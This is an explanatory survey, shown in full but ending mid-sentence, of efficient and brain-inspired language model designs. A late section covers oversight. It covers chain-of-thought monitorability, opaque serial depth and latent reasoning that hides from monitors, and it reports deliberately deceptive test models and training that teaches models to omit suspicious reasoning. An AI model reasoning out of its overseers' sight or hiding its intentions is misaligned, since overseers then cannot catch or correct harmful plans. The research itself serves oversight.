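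A high output speed doesn't guarantee a quick reply, because a reasoning model writes its reasoning first. Artificial Analysis measured waits of 2.2 to 3.6 seconds before Mercury 2.5's answer began.

The programmer Simon Willison timed two of Google's diffusion models. DiffusionGemma wrote 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds through Nvidia's cloud service, or about 550 a second including overheads, gentic.news reports. He had recorded 857 tokens a second for Gemini Diffusion in 2025. Diffusion models are therefore also fast when outsiders test them, but the advertised speeds are closer to an upper limit than to what a customer should expect.

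### One user or many

Google's speeds in the table are for a single request. With only one request to serve, an autoregressive model leaves the chip's arithmetic units mostly idle during memory reads. DiffusionGemma uses them to process 256 positions in each pass. A pass takes 13.6 milliseconds, less than three times as long as Gemma 4 needs for one token. At 19.74 accepted tokens per pass, that is about 1,456 tokens a second.

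On a busy server, batching already fills that idle capacity, so diffusion's extra arithmetic takes up capacity that could serve other requests. DiffusionGemma processes a typical block about 13 times, including the pass that stores it. In Google DeepMind's test, Gemma 4 began to produce more total tokens than DiffusionGemma at around 32 simultaneous requests. A provider that can fill its chips with requests may therefore pay more per token for diffusion, even though diffusion gives customers faster answers when the server is lightly loaded.

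Better software could move this crossover. Google had not tuned DiffusionGemma for large batches, and *BlockServe* (2026) reports that batching requests block by block raised LLaDA's throughput on a programming test from 231.5 to 552.6 tokens a second. Diffusion could also have an advantage with long contexts, because it reads the KV cache once for about 20 tokens instead of once for each token. Google DeepMind suggests this could help agents, but left tests under realistic traffic to future work.

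### Does revising make the text better?

Some diffusion models can correct early mistakes, an advantage that advocates claim for diffusion models in general. An autoregressive model can't change earlier text and can only add a correction later. Plain masked diffusion can't change earlier choices either, since a token stays fixed once the sampler has accepted it. Some models add remasking, which hides accepted tokens again so that the network can replace them. DiffusionGemma doesn't use masks. It starts each block with random tokens from the vocabulary and can change any of them until the block is finished.

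Revision helps diffusion models. Kuleshov and colleagues measured this with MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text resembles human text. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04. Remasking, which lets the model revise tokens it has already generated, scored 0.40 with 1,024 passes and 0.66 with 4,096. It recovered much of the quality lost to parallel sampling, but it took many passes and still fell short of an autoregressive model, which scored 0.76.

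Google DeepMind gives an arithmetic example where both models had to state the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but revised it to −15 and then −25 as it generated the reasoning below. This is a single selected example, and an autoregressive model that reasons before it answers avoids the problem. Fine-tuning also raised the share of Sudoku puzzles DiffusionGemma solved from zero to over 80%. It can therefore learn a task with no natural left-to-right order, but showing that revision was the reason would require a comparison with an autoregressive model fine-tuned on the same puzzles.

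The evidence on controllability comes mostly from science. Here the word means steering the output towards a measurable property, such as how strongly a molecule binds to its target. In one method, a classifier estimates at each pass how likely a candidate sequence is to have the property, and the sampler adds this to the model's own preference:

score = γ log p(property | candidate) + log p(candidate)

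A larger γ gives the property more weight and makes the output less natural. Kuleshov and colleagues reported that diffusion achieved more of the desired property than autoregressive generation at a similar level of naturalness. There is little sign of this advantage when models follow ordinary instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit requirements, DiffusionGemma scored 97.4 when generating by diffusion and 97.2 when generating one token at a time, while Gemma 4 scored 98.7.

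### What customers use them for

Inception sells Mercury 3 through its own service and through Baseten, OpenRouter and Vercel. Microsoft also offers Mercury 2 in its model catalogue. The list price of Mercury 2.5 was $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens, with an 80% discount at launch. Google gives DiffusionGemma away under a permissive licence and calls it experimental.

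Inception targets tasks in which people or programs are waiting for many short replies. Ermon cites search services that rewrite queries and rank results, and OpenCall, whose telephone agents typically get a response from Mercury in about 170 milliseconds. Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, uses Mercury to condense long sessions, choose between models and search for tools. Inception says this cut the time to condense a session from about 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%. Ermon says that in coding agents, Mercury does these supporting jobs while another model may plan or write the code.

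## What have small recursive and brain-inspired networks shown?

Diffusion models revise a draft of the text over several passes, while some much smaller networks revise an internal state and output only the finished answer. Their best-known results are on puzzles, and most of these networks can't do any other task. Their developers often compare them to the brain, although several are built from transformer layers.

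The main test is ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task usually shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder version. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs both, publishes some of the tasks and holds others back to check developers' claims.

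### One small network, used many times

The Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe it, the model has 27 million parameters, divided between a fast module F and a slow module G. Both modules consist of ordinary transformer blocks. If x is the puzzle, the model computes

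fast ← F(fast + slow + x), twice
slow ← G(slow + fast), once

and then repeats all three updates. Each module has 4 layers, so these six updates amount to 24 layers of processing. The model then reads an answer from the slow state and can start another pass from where it stopped. With the maximum of 16 passes, the puzzle goes through 384 layers. A network with 384 separate layers of the same size would need about 1.3 billion parameters.

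Training compares the model's answer with the correct one after every pass and updates the parameters each time. The error signal doesn't travel back into earlier passes, which saves a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues justify the two speeds by analogy with slow and fast rhythms in the brain.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the analogy and one of the modules. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), developed at Samsung, has a single network f with 2 layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer y and a set of intermediate results z:

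z ← f(x + y + z), six times
y ← f(y + z), once

Three rounds make up one pass of 42 layers, and there are again up to 16 passes. The network can do both kinds of update because only one of them includes the puzzle x.

Both models learned Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles and maze-solving from 1,000 mazes. For ARC-AGI-1, they trained on the example pairs from 960 tasks, including the 400 public tasks used to test them, but not on the test answers. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids produced about 1,000 variants of each task.

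| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, direct answer | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 29.6% | 2.4% | 87.4% | 0.0% |

Removing attention improved results on Sudoku's 9-by-9 grid but worsened them on grids of up to 30 by 30. The version that did best on ARC-AGI is therefore still a small transformer applied repeatedly.

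These scores attracted attention because some large language models did worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists scores on ARC-AGI-1 of 15.8% for DeepSeek R1 and 37.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though xAI's Grok 4 had already scored 66.7%. General-purpose models have since nearly solved the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a verified score of 98%, at $0.52 per task.

### Where HRM's score came from

Wang and colleagues credited HRM's design with roughly doubling the plain transformer's score. But their comparison changed the architecture and added repeated refinement at the same time. ARC Prize separated the two in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first confirmed that the result was real, with HRM scoring 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public tasks:

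- **Hierarchy:** An ordinary transformer of the same size, placed in the same training system, came within about 5 points of HRM. Some of that gap may reflect HRM's greater use of computation.
- **Refinement:** Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.
- **Training on other puzzles:** HRM still scored 31%, down from 41%, when it trained only on the examples from the 400 test tasks.

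Refinement mattered mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with a single pass. This is good evidence that the hierarchy contributed little on ARC-AGI-1, but not that recursion within a pass is useless in general. On Sudoku, TRM's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 87.4% when training traced errors through a whole round of seven updates instead of only the last step.

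The third result shows how these models differ from a language model. When HRM answers, it receives the new grid and an identification code, but not the task's example pairs. It must have learned the rule for that code during training, so it has to be trained on a new puzzle's examples before it can solve the puzzle. ARC Prize's run on 100 hidden tasks therefore took more than nine hours and cost $1.48 per task.

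TRM has the same restriction. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy falls to zero if the code is blank or random, and that voting over 1,000 variants of each puzzle adds about 11 points. The parameter count of 7 million is also misleading because it excludes the codes. Each variant of each task has its own learned vector of 512 numbers, which adds up to about 490 million numbers for 960 tasks with 1,000 variants each.

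An even smaller network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, according to ARC Prize (2025). TRM's paper won ARC Prize's top paper award that year. Puzzle-specific training is an interesting way to learn from few examples, but neither network can answer a question in English.

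### Can the same idea run a language model?

Sapient has tried to build a general model this way. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for about $1,500. The model has a fast and a slow module, each with 16 transformer layers, and generates text one token at a time. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, the knowledge test mentioned earlier. Open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters have similar scores, but took 96 to 432 times as much computation to train.

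Most of that saving can't be credited to recursion. HRM-Text learned only from questions paired with answers, whereas the other models spent most of their training on general text. Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on the same material with the same amount of computation, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Model with 1 billion parameters | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
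|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained to predict questions and answers | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Transformer, trained to predict answers only, with two-way attention over the question | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM-Text, trained in the second way | 60.7% | 84.5% |

The training method added 12.6 points on MMLU, and the recursive design added another 7.6. On GSM8K, the training method added almost three times as much as the design. The gain from recursion is still substantial, and HRM-Text scored 82.2% on a reading test, compared with 77.0% for a deeper transformer with 3 billion parameters. But these are the developer's own results, and the largest HRM-Text model it tested had 1 billion parameters. A version that shared one set of parameters between the modules, as TRM does, was unstable at that size. Recursion also makes the model slower to use, because each token needs about four times the computation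 of a single pass through the same parameters.

### Pathway's BDH

BDH, short for Dragon Hatchling, is a design from the Californian company Pathway that is meant for language as well as puzzles. Its memory works much like the simplest linear attention, which adds v kᵀ to a state S. For a single entry of S, that rule is

Sₐᵦ ← Sₐᵦ + vₐ kᵦ

If each coordinate of k and v represents an artificial neuron, Sₐᵦ is the strength of the connection between neurons a and b. It grows when both are active and depends on no other neuron, a local update rule that neuroscientists call Hebbian learning. BDH also sets negative activations to zero, which leaves most neurons inactive at any moment. If 5% of the neurons in each of k and v are active, only 0.25% of the connections change.

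Pathway claims that these properties make the model easier to interpret. In an ordinary transformer, positive and negative activations can cancel out, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In BDH, an active neuron can only add to the signal, and having few neurons active leaves less to inspect. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports individual connections that strengthen whenever the text mentions a particular concept. These examples show that some parts of the model are readable, but not that a person could predict its behaviour from its connections. A large model would have enormously many connections.

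In August 2026, Pathway published results for BDH-CQ, a puzzle solver with 150 million parameters. According to *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a task's examples one after another, stores what they have in common in its recurrent state, and then works on the new grid through repeated internal updates. Its parameters stay fixed, and its training included no examples from the test tasks. BDH-CQ can therefore attempt an unfamiliar puzzle immediately, which HRM and TRM can't do. It writes no intermediate steps, so an overseer has no chain of thought to read.

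BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, or 29.5%. Researchers from Bielik AI and New York University, who also co-authored the BDH-CQ paper, reproduced the score through the running service, without access to the model's weights. Pathway (2026) says that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, also replicated the results, but it lists him among its investors and advisers. The score is probably sound, though none of these checks was fully independent.

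The cost is less certain. Pathway calculated $0.0007 per task from 0.85 seconds of computing on an Nvidia H200 chip rented at $3 an hour. Elsewhere, the same paper gives $0.00265 per task for the same score and doesn't explain the difference. Pathway compares BDH-CQ with the cheapest setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2% at $0.04 per task, or about $0.008 after a price cut. At the reduced price, Luna costs about 11 times as much as BDH-CQ by the lower estimate and 3 times as much by the higher one. The comparison is also between Pathway's hardware cost and the price OpenAI charges customers.

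Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* (2026) acknowledges that the model is specialised for visual puzzles, while Luna is a general model. BDH-CQ was trained on large collections of ARC-style tasks. In one experiment, it had to sort coloured bars after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was almost always right with up to five bars, but it solved only 8 of 24 cases with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding one example with eight bars raised its score on a set of eight-bar cases from 0 to 13 out of 24, so it had partly failed to extend the rule beyond the lengths it had seen.

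Pathway says early experiments show that the architecture scales like a transformer up to 600 billion parameters, but Engdahl and colleagues give no data for this. They also keep the model's dimensions and exact update rules secret, so outsiders can't check whether BDH-CQ is as interpretable as Pathway says BDH is.

### What is left of the worm in Liquid AI's models?

Liquid AI, which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2023, took its name from networks inspired by the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons but can search for food and avoid danger. In a liquid time-constant network, the state x of each neuron follows a differential equation:

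dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here τ and A are learned constants, and f is a positive number computed from the input and the neurons' current states. A larger f makes the neuron respond faster. With τ = 1 second, the response time is 1 second if f is near 0, and 0.1 seconds if f = 9. Mamba's variable step size, described earlier, has a similar effect. In 2020, the researchers showed that 19 such neurons could keep a car in its lane, with a conventional network processing the camera images. This control task is much narrower than general language modeling.

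Liquid AI's language models are structured differently from the worm-inspired networks. LFM2.5-1.2B, from January 2026, has 16 layers and solves no differential equations. Ten layers are short convolutions, which mix each token with the two before it and use gates computed from the input. The other six use grouped-query attention, as Llama 3 does. LFM2-8B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model from 2025, has 18 convolution layers and 6 attention layers. The input-dependent gates keep part of the original idea, but these models are hybrids designed to run quickly on phones and laptops. Results from the worm-inspired networks are therefore not evidence about how Liquid AI's language models behave.

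### Spiking networks and energy

Most artificial neurons send a number at every step, even if it is zero. A spiking neuron adds up its input over time, sends a brief pulse once the total passes a threshold, and then resets. The brain works roughly like this, and silent neurons use little energy.

The engineering argument is that a chip can skip all the work for a neuron that doesn't fire, and can add instead of multiplying for one that does, because each pulse has a value of 1. If an activation becomes three pulses, a connection of strength w contributes w + w + w. Common estimates for an older 45-nanometre chip are that a 16-bit multiplication and addition together use about 1.5 picojoules, compared with 0.03 for adding two 8-bit integers.

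An ordinary GPU benefits little from the zeros in a spiking model. It multiplies whole blocks of numbers together, and a zero normally takes as much time as any other number. Skipping scattered zeros would break up the regular pattern of computation that makes the chip fast. Memory access also uses energy, and fetching a number from external memory can use hundreds of times as much as adding it. To save much energy, a spiking model needs a chip that starts work only when a pulse arrives and keeps most of its data nearby.

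*SpikingBrain* (2025), from a Chinese project, presents two brain-inspired general language models, a 7-billion-parameter model with linear attention and a 76-billion-parameter hybrid, both developed on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. It claims that they match many open transformers after training on less than 2% as much data. But the developers continued training existing language models, so the figure leaves out the data used to train those models originally.

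*SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes a successor, reports that the smaller model began its answer more than 100 times as fast on inputs of 4 million tokens. Linear attention alone can explain this kind of speed-up, without spikes. The paper also reports a theoretical energy reduction of more than 40 times. That figure comes from comparing the model's arithmetic with 16-bit multiplication and addition, not from measuring the electricity it used on MetaX's GPUs.

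## Do the efficient designs make a model safer or harder to oversee?

Most of the designs described so far aim to save computation or memory, but they also affect how well people can oversee a model. Oversight and safety involve three separate properties: whether researchers can interpret the model's internal computation, whether its reasoning appears as readable text, and whether it behaves reliably, for example by refusing harmful requests. A model might refuse every harmful request without anyone understanding why, or write out clear reasoning that leads to a harmful act.

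### Interpreting a model without attention

Researchers developed most interpretability methods on transformers. Many of these methods work on the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer adds its output to. Mamba and RWKV also have a residual stream, so those methods have a good chance of working on them.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried several transformer interpretability methods on recurrent models. One was steering, which adds a vector to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering had little effect on some behaviours in both models, including flattery of the user. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also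 changed behaviour.

Their test of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, matters more for oversight. They trained models to answer falsely when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and truthfully when it contained "Alice". Probes trained only on easy questions with "Alice" could still pick out the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob", in Mamba as in the transformer. They ranked a true case above a false one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is far from a reliable lie detector, but the method doesn't depend on attention.

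Methods for locating facts also carry over from transformers to Mamba. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) ran one prompt about Michael Jordan's sport and another about Pelé's. They copied single internal vectors from the first run into the second to see which moved the answer from soccer towards basketball. The important vectors were at the last token of the name in the earlier and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in later layers, which matches earlier findings on transformers. The researchers could also change one fact by editing a single matrix.

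Researchers use sparse autoencoders to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature has a recognisable meaning. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that most features were similar in Mamba and a transformer. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found no systematic difference, but the models had only 130 million and 70 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about commercial ones.

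The recurrent state is harder to study. An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces vectors, whereas a layer such as Gated DeltaNet writes a matrix to its state. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) built a dictionary of matrices with the same form as these writes, then compared replacing one of the model's writes with the closest dictionary entry to deleting the write. In a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, replacement kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4% of the positions tested. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the same method did no better than chance. Retraining the dictionary from a different random start reproduced fewer than 1% of its entries, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the model's true units of memory.

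Overseeing a hybrid model requires tools for both kinds of layer. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) switched off either the 18 linear-attention layers or the 6 full-attention layers of the small Qwen3.5 model. Its MMLU score fell from 48.9% to 25.0% or 21.4%, about what guessing would give. An overseer who studied only the full-attention layers would miss computation that the model depends on.

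### What a compressed state hides

An attention map lists how much weight each token gives to every earlier one. The state S of a linear-attention head doesn't record which token contributed what, but an investigator who still has the text can recover this information. For Mamba-2, the table L ⊙ QKᵀ from the section on state-space models gives the weight of every earlier token, though calculating it requires the quadratic computation that the recurrent form avoids. An investigator who has only a saved state can't calculate these weights.

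Precise experiments are also harder in Mamba than in a transformer, where a researcher can set one attention weight to zero and see whether the answer changes. Sen Sharma and colleagues had difficulty cutting a single connection in Mamba, because a nonlinear convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state. They could block a token's influence on all later tokens, which is a cruder test.

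An attention map is weak evidence of what caused a model's output. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, but their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. Their contributions then have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more than five times as much. After several layers, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens, and later layers can cancel what a head adds. Researchers have to intervene to establish a cause in either design, so losing easy interventions is more serious than losing the map.

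### Why transformers write out long reasoning

People can read a model's chain of thought without interpretability tools. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argue that this offers a valuable but fragile way to catch misbehaviour. They explain that information in a transformer moves from earlier to later layers and from earlier to later tokens. It can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through a token that the model writes and then reads. A model with 32 layers can therefore perform only a limited number of consecutive steps before it must write something down. Longer reasoning has to use the text as working memory, and people can usually read that text because pre-training teaches models to use words much as people do.

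Linear attention and Mamba keep this bottleneck. Their recurrent state carries information from token to token only within each layer, so a result from the last layer can still reach the first only through a written token. Removing the bottleneck requires a different kind of recurrence, in which the network feeds its last layer's output back into its first layer.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations that doesn't pass through anything readable. They derived these upper bounds, up to constant factors, for L layers, vectors of D numbers and T tokens:

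| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with N hidden reasoning steps | N·L(log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion, if the drafts are readable | The depth of one pass |
| Hidden memory kept between conversations | No bound from L, T and D |

The logarithms appear because a circuit can add n numbers in pairs, which takes log₂ n rounds. Depth therefore grows slowly as a model gets larger. The bound is 4,490 operations for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion.

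Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a similar estimate for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L(4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

For the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624 at 131,072 tokens and only 2,720 at a million.

The bound for recurrent networks assumes that updates happen one after another, which is too pessimistic for Mamba. Its updates can be merged in pairs, so depth grows only with log T. The delta rule lies in between, because merging two of its updates means multiplying two matrices, which takes about 8 steps for a state of 128 by 128 numbers. For 131,072 tokens, 17 rounds of merging would take about 136 steps, whereas adding up attention's weighted values takes 17. This probably explains why Sheffield and colleagues found significantly more depth per layer in Kimi K3 than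 in standard transformers, which they consider somewhat concerning. The same property helps delta-rule models follow a series of swaps without writing down each step.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Coconut, a 2024 method from Meta, removes the bottleneck on purpose. As *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes such models, each hidden step turns the network's final vector h into the next input e:

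eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where g leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned function. A written token carries only about 17 bits, but a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can carry up to 65,536. Every hidden step also adds the depth of a whole pass. With 1,000 such steps, a model of the small Llama's size would reach a depth of about 2.6 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model reasoning in text with a depth above 17,000.

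Recurrent-depth models, or looped transformers, such as HRM-Text, run the same layers several times before they write each token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as a 120-layer transformer, so a little looping needn't make much difference to oversight. But a developer can increase the number of loops without adding parameters, and the model could then do much more of its reasoning without writing it out.

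Researchers can recover some of this hidden reasoning. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe partly reconstructed the intermediate calculations of Coconut and a similar model, CODI, on math problems. Ramjee used probes to detect misaligned reasoning in a deliberately compromised Coconut-style model even when its output looked harmless. Such probes are promising, but someone has to decide in advance what they should detect, whereas a person reading text can also notice an unexpected plan.

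How easy a diffusion model is to oversee depends on whether its unfinished drafts count as readable. If they do, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque depth at 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model. If they don't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes, which is usually 12 to 16 and at most 48. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that even readable drafts may explain less than a chain of thought, because they don't have to set out the reasoning in order.

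### Written reasoning can also mislead

Transformers don't always write down the reasons for their answers. Korbak and colleagues call chains of thought incomplete, and their argument for monitoring them applies only to tasks that need long reasoning. A harmful act that needs little planning could leave no trace in the text. Training can also make the text less informative. The wording may drift away from ordinary language if only correct final answers are rewarded, and rewarding reasoning that looks good may teach a model to leave out anything that looks bad.

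In 2025, the reasoning that models wrote out was still mostly useful for monitoring them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. However, the method measures how models reason by default and doesn't test whether they could hide something from a monitor.

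When a model becomes harder to monitor, it can be difficult to identify why. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessors, according to Sheffield and colleagues. Some reports suggest that it is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, but they say the cause of the decline in monitorability is unclear. Their measure depends on a model's design and on how developers first trained it to write, so it wouldn't register a change in training that made the text harder to understand.

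### Do the designs behave differently?

Defences built for transformers seem to work on other designs. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied the internal direction that governs refusal in transformer, state-space, recurrent and hybrid models. A detector of harmful requests trained on a transformer also worked on a state-space model, after a rotation to align the two models' internal spaces. Strengthening the refusal direction whenever a detector flagged a request made attempts to bypass refusals less successful in all four families. However, developers must find where to read the signal in each design.

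This result doesn't show which design refuses more reliably. There appears to be no published comparison of refusal rates between transformers, recurrent models and hybrids matched for size, data and safety training. Without one, a difference in refusal rates between two commercial models could come entirely from how their developers trained them.

There is better evidence on error rates. In Nvidia's matched comparison, pure Mamba-2 was much worse than the transformer or the hybrid at retrieving details from long texts. This could become a safety problem if a model fails to retrieve a rule stated at the start of a long conversation, but Nvidia didn't test that.

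Borobia and colleagues removed 6 random layers out of 24 and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. It rose about 5,400-fold in the small Qwen3.5 hybrid and 641,000-fold in an older, smaller Qwen transformer. This is weak evidence that hybrids are more robust, because both models were badly broken on average and the hybrid's average depended heavily on whether the removed layers included the first one. The experiment is relevant to compressing models, but it didn't test whether they refuse harmful requests, and neither model had gone through instruction or safety training.

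### Cheaper tokens or fewer tokens

Whether efficiency helps or harms oversight depends largely on how a design saves computation. Linear attention and smaller caches reduce the computation needed for long written reasoning, which gives developers less reason to abandon it. Mixture-of-experts models may also reduce hidden reasoning. Using the same automatic method for both models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion parameters per token and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. However, they used a much shorter text for the mixture-of-experts model.

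Hidden reasoning saves computation by skipping the written tokens that people could read to oversee the model, so its commercial benefit conflicts directly with oversight. Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh this loss of oversight before they adopt a new architecture. Sheffield and colleagues recommend publishing each model's opaque depth, which a company can calculate before training the model.

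## Would a world model that plans be safer than a language model?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks safety should come from how a system chooses its actions. Training shapes a language model's behaviour, and its developers can then only test whether the training worked. LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, instead proposes giving an agent an explicit objective and a model of the world, and having it search for actions that achieve the objective.

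### An agent in six modules

As LeCun (2023) presented it in a talk at MIT, the agent has six parts:

| Module | Function |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world |
| World model | Predicts the states that possible actions would lead to |
| Cost | Computes a number, called "discomfort", for each state |
| Actor | Finds the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost |
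| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task |

Suppose a household robot has to clear a table. Perception locates the plates, and the actor proposes a series of movements. The world model predicts where the plates would end up, and the cost module scores the result. The actor revises its proposal until the predicted cost stops falling. The robot then makes the first movement and repeats the cycle. In the 2022 design, the developers fix one part of the cost, and another part learns to estimate future costs from the states in memory.

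Guardrails are additional cost terms. The actor looks for the action sequence a that minimises

C(a) = C_task(ŝ) + λ₁G₁(ŝ) + λ₂G₂(ŝ) + …

where ŝ stands for the predicted states, each G is large if a predicted state breaks a rule, and each λ sets how much that rule counts. A rule can also be a hard limit that excludes any plan predicted to break it.

In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". According to an unofficial podcast summary by Stellar Moments, he argues that nobody can guarantee a language model's behaviour because its training covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. An objective-driven agent would apply its guardrails every time it plans. Because these guardrails are separate from the world model, developers could add a rule without retraining it, whereas a language model's knowledge and learned behaviour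 share the same parameters.

### Do a language model's errors compound?

LeCun has also argued that autoregressive generation is bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose each token has an independent probability e of making the answer wrong, and no later token can repair the damage. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, this is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

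The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. Models can correct earlier mistakes, as Gemma 4 did in the arithmetic example in the section on diffusion models. Errors also tend to occur at a few difficult decisions rather than at every token. When DiffusionGemma wrote one token at a time, it solved 84.2% of the AIME 2026 problems, and its answers in Google DeepMind's tests averaged about 5,200 tokens. If its AIME answers were that long and the formula held, the model would make only one fatal error in about 30,000 tokens. It is more plausible that most errors are not fatal.

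World models have a similar problem, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its model's accuracy declines the further ahead it predicts. An agent that plans with a world model can limit the error by observing the world again after each action, but a language-model agent can do the same by reading the result of each command before it writes the next.

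### How JEPA learns to predict

LeCun prefers to build world models with the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts an abstract representation of a scene, so it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A video generator has to predict every pixel, including those details.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video, learns by filling in hidden parts of a video. An encoder E turns the visible parts x into vectors. A second encoder Ē does the same for the complete video y, and a predictor P estimates the vectors of the hidden parts. Training minimises

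L = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

where m marks the hidden positions and ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences.

This loss is zero if both encoders produce the same constant vector for every video and the predictor outputs that constant, even though the vector carries no information about the video. A pixel predictor can't collapse in this way because its targets are the video's actual pixels.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by setting the second encoder's parameters to a slowly moving average of the first's, rather than training them directly. This works in practice, although constant representations would still give a loss of zero. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, uses a regulariser instead. One term of its loss pulls together the representations of related views, such as two nearby frames. The other penalises the model unless its representations as a whole follow a Gaussian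 distribution, or bell curve, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Constant representations have a variance of 0, so their penalty is large.

A JEPA can be built from transformers. V-JEPA 2's encoders are transformers with up to 1 billion parameters, and its predictor for robots is another transformer with 24 layers and about 300 million parameters. The main differences from a language model are what the network learns to predict and how the system chooses actions.

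### Planning by searching for low energy

An energy function assigns low numbers to things that fit together and high numbers to things that don't. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to add up to 1. The robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, measures how well a series of actions fits a goal:

energy(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z represents the current camera image along with the arm's position, and z_goal represents an image of the desired result. The planner searches for a low energy with the cross-entropy method:

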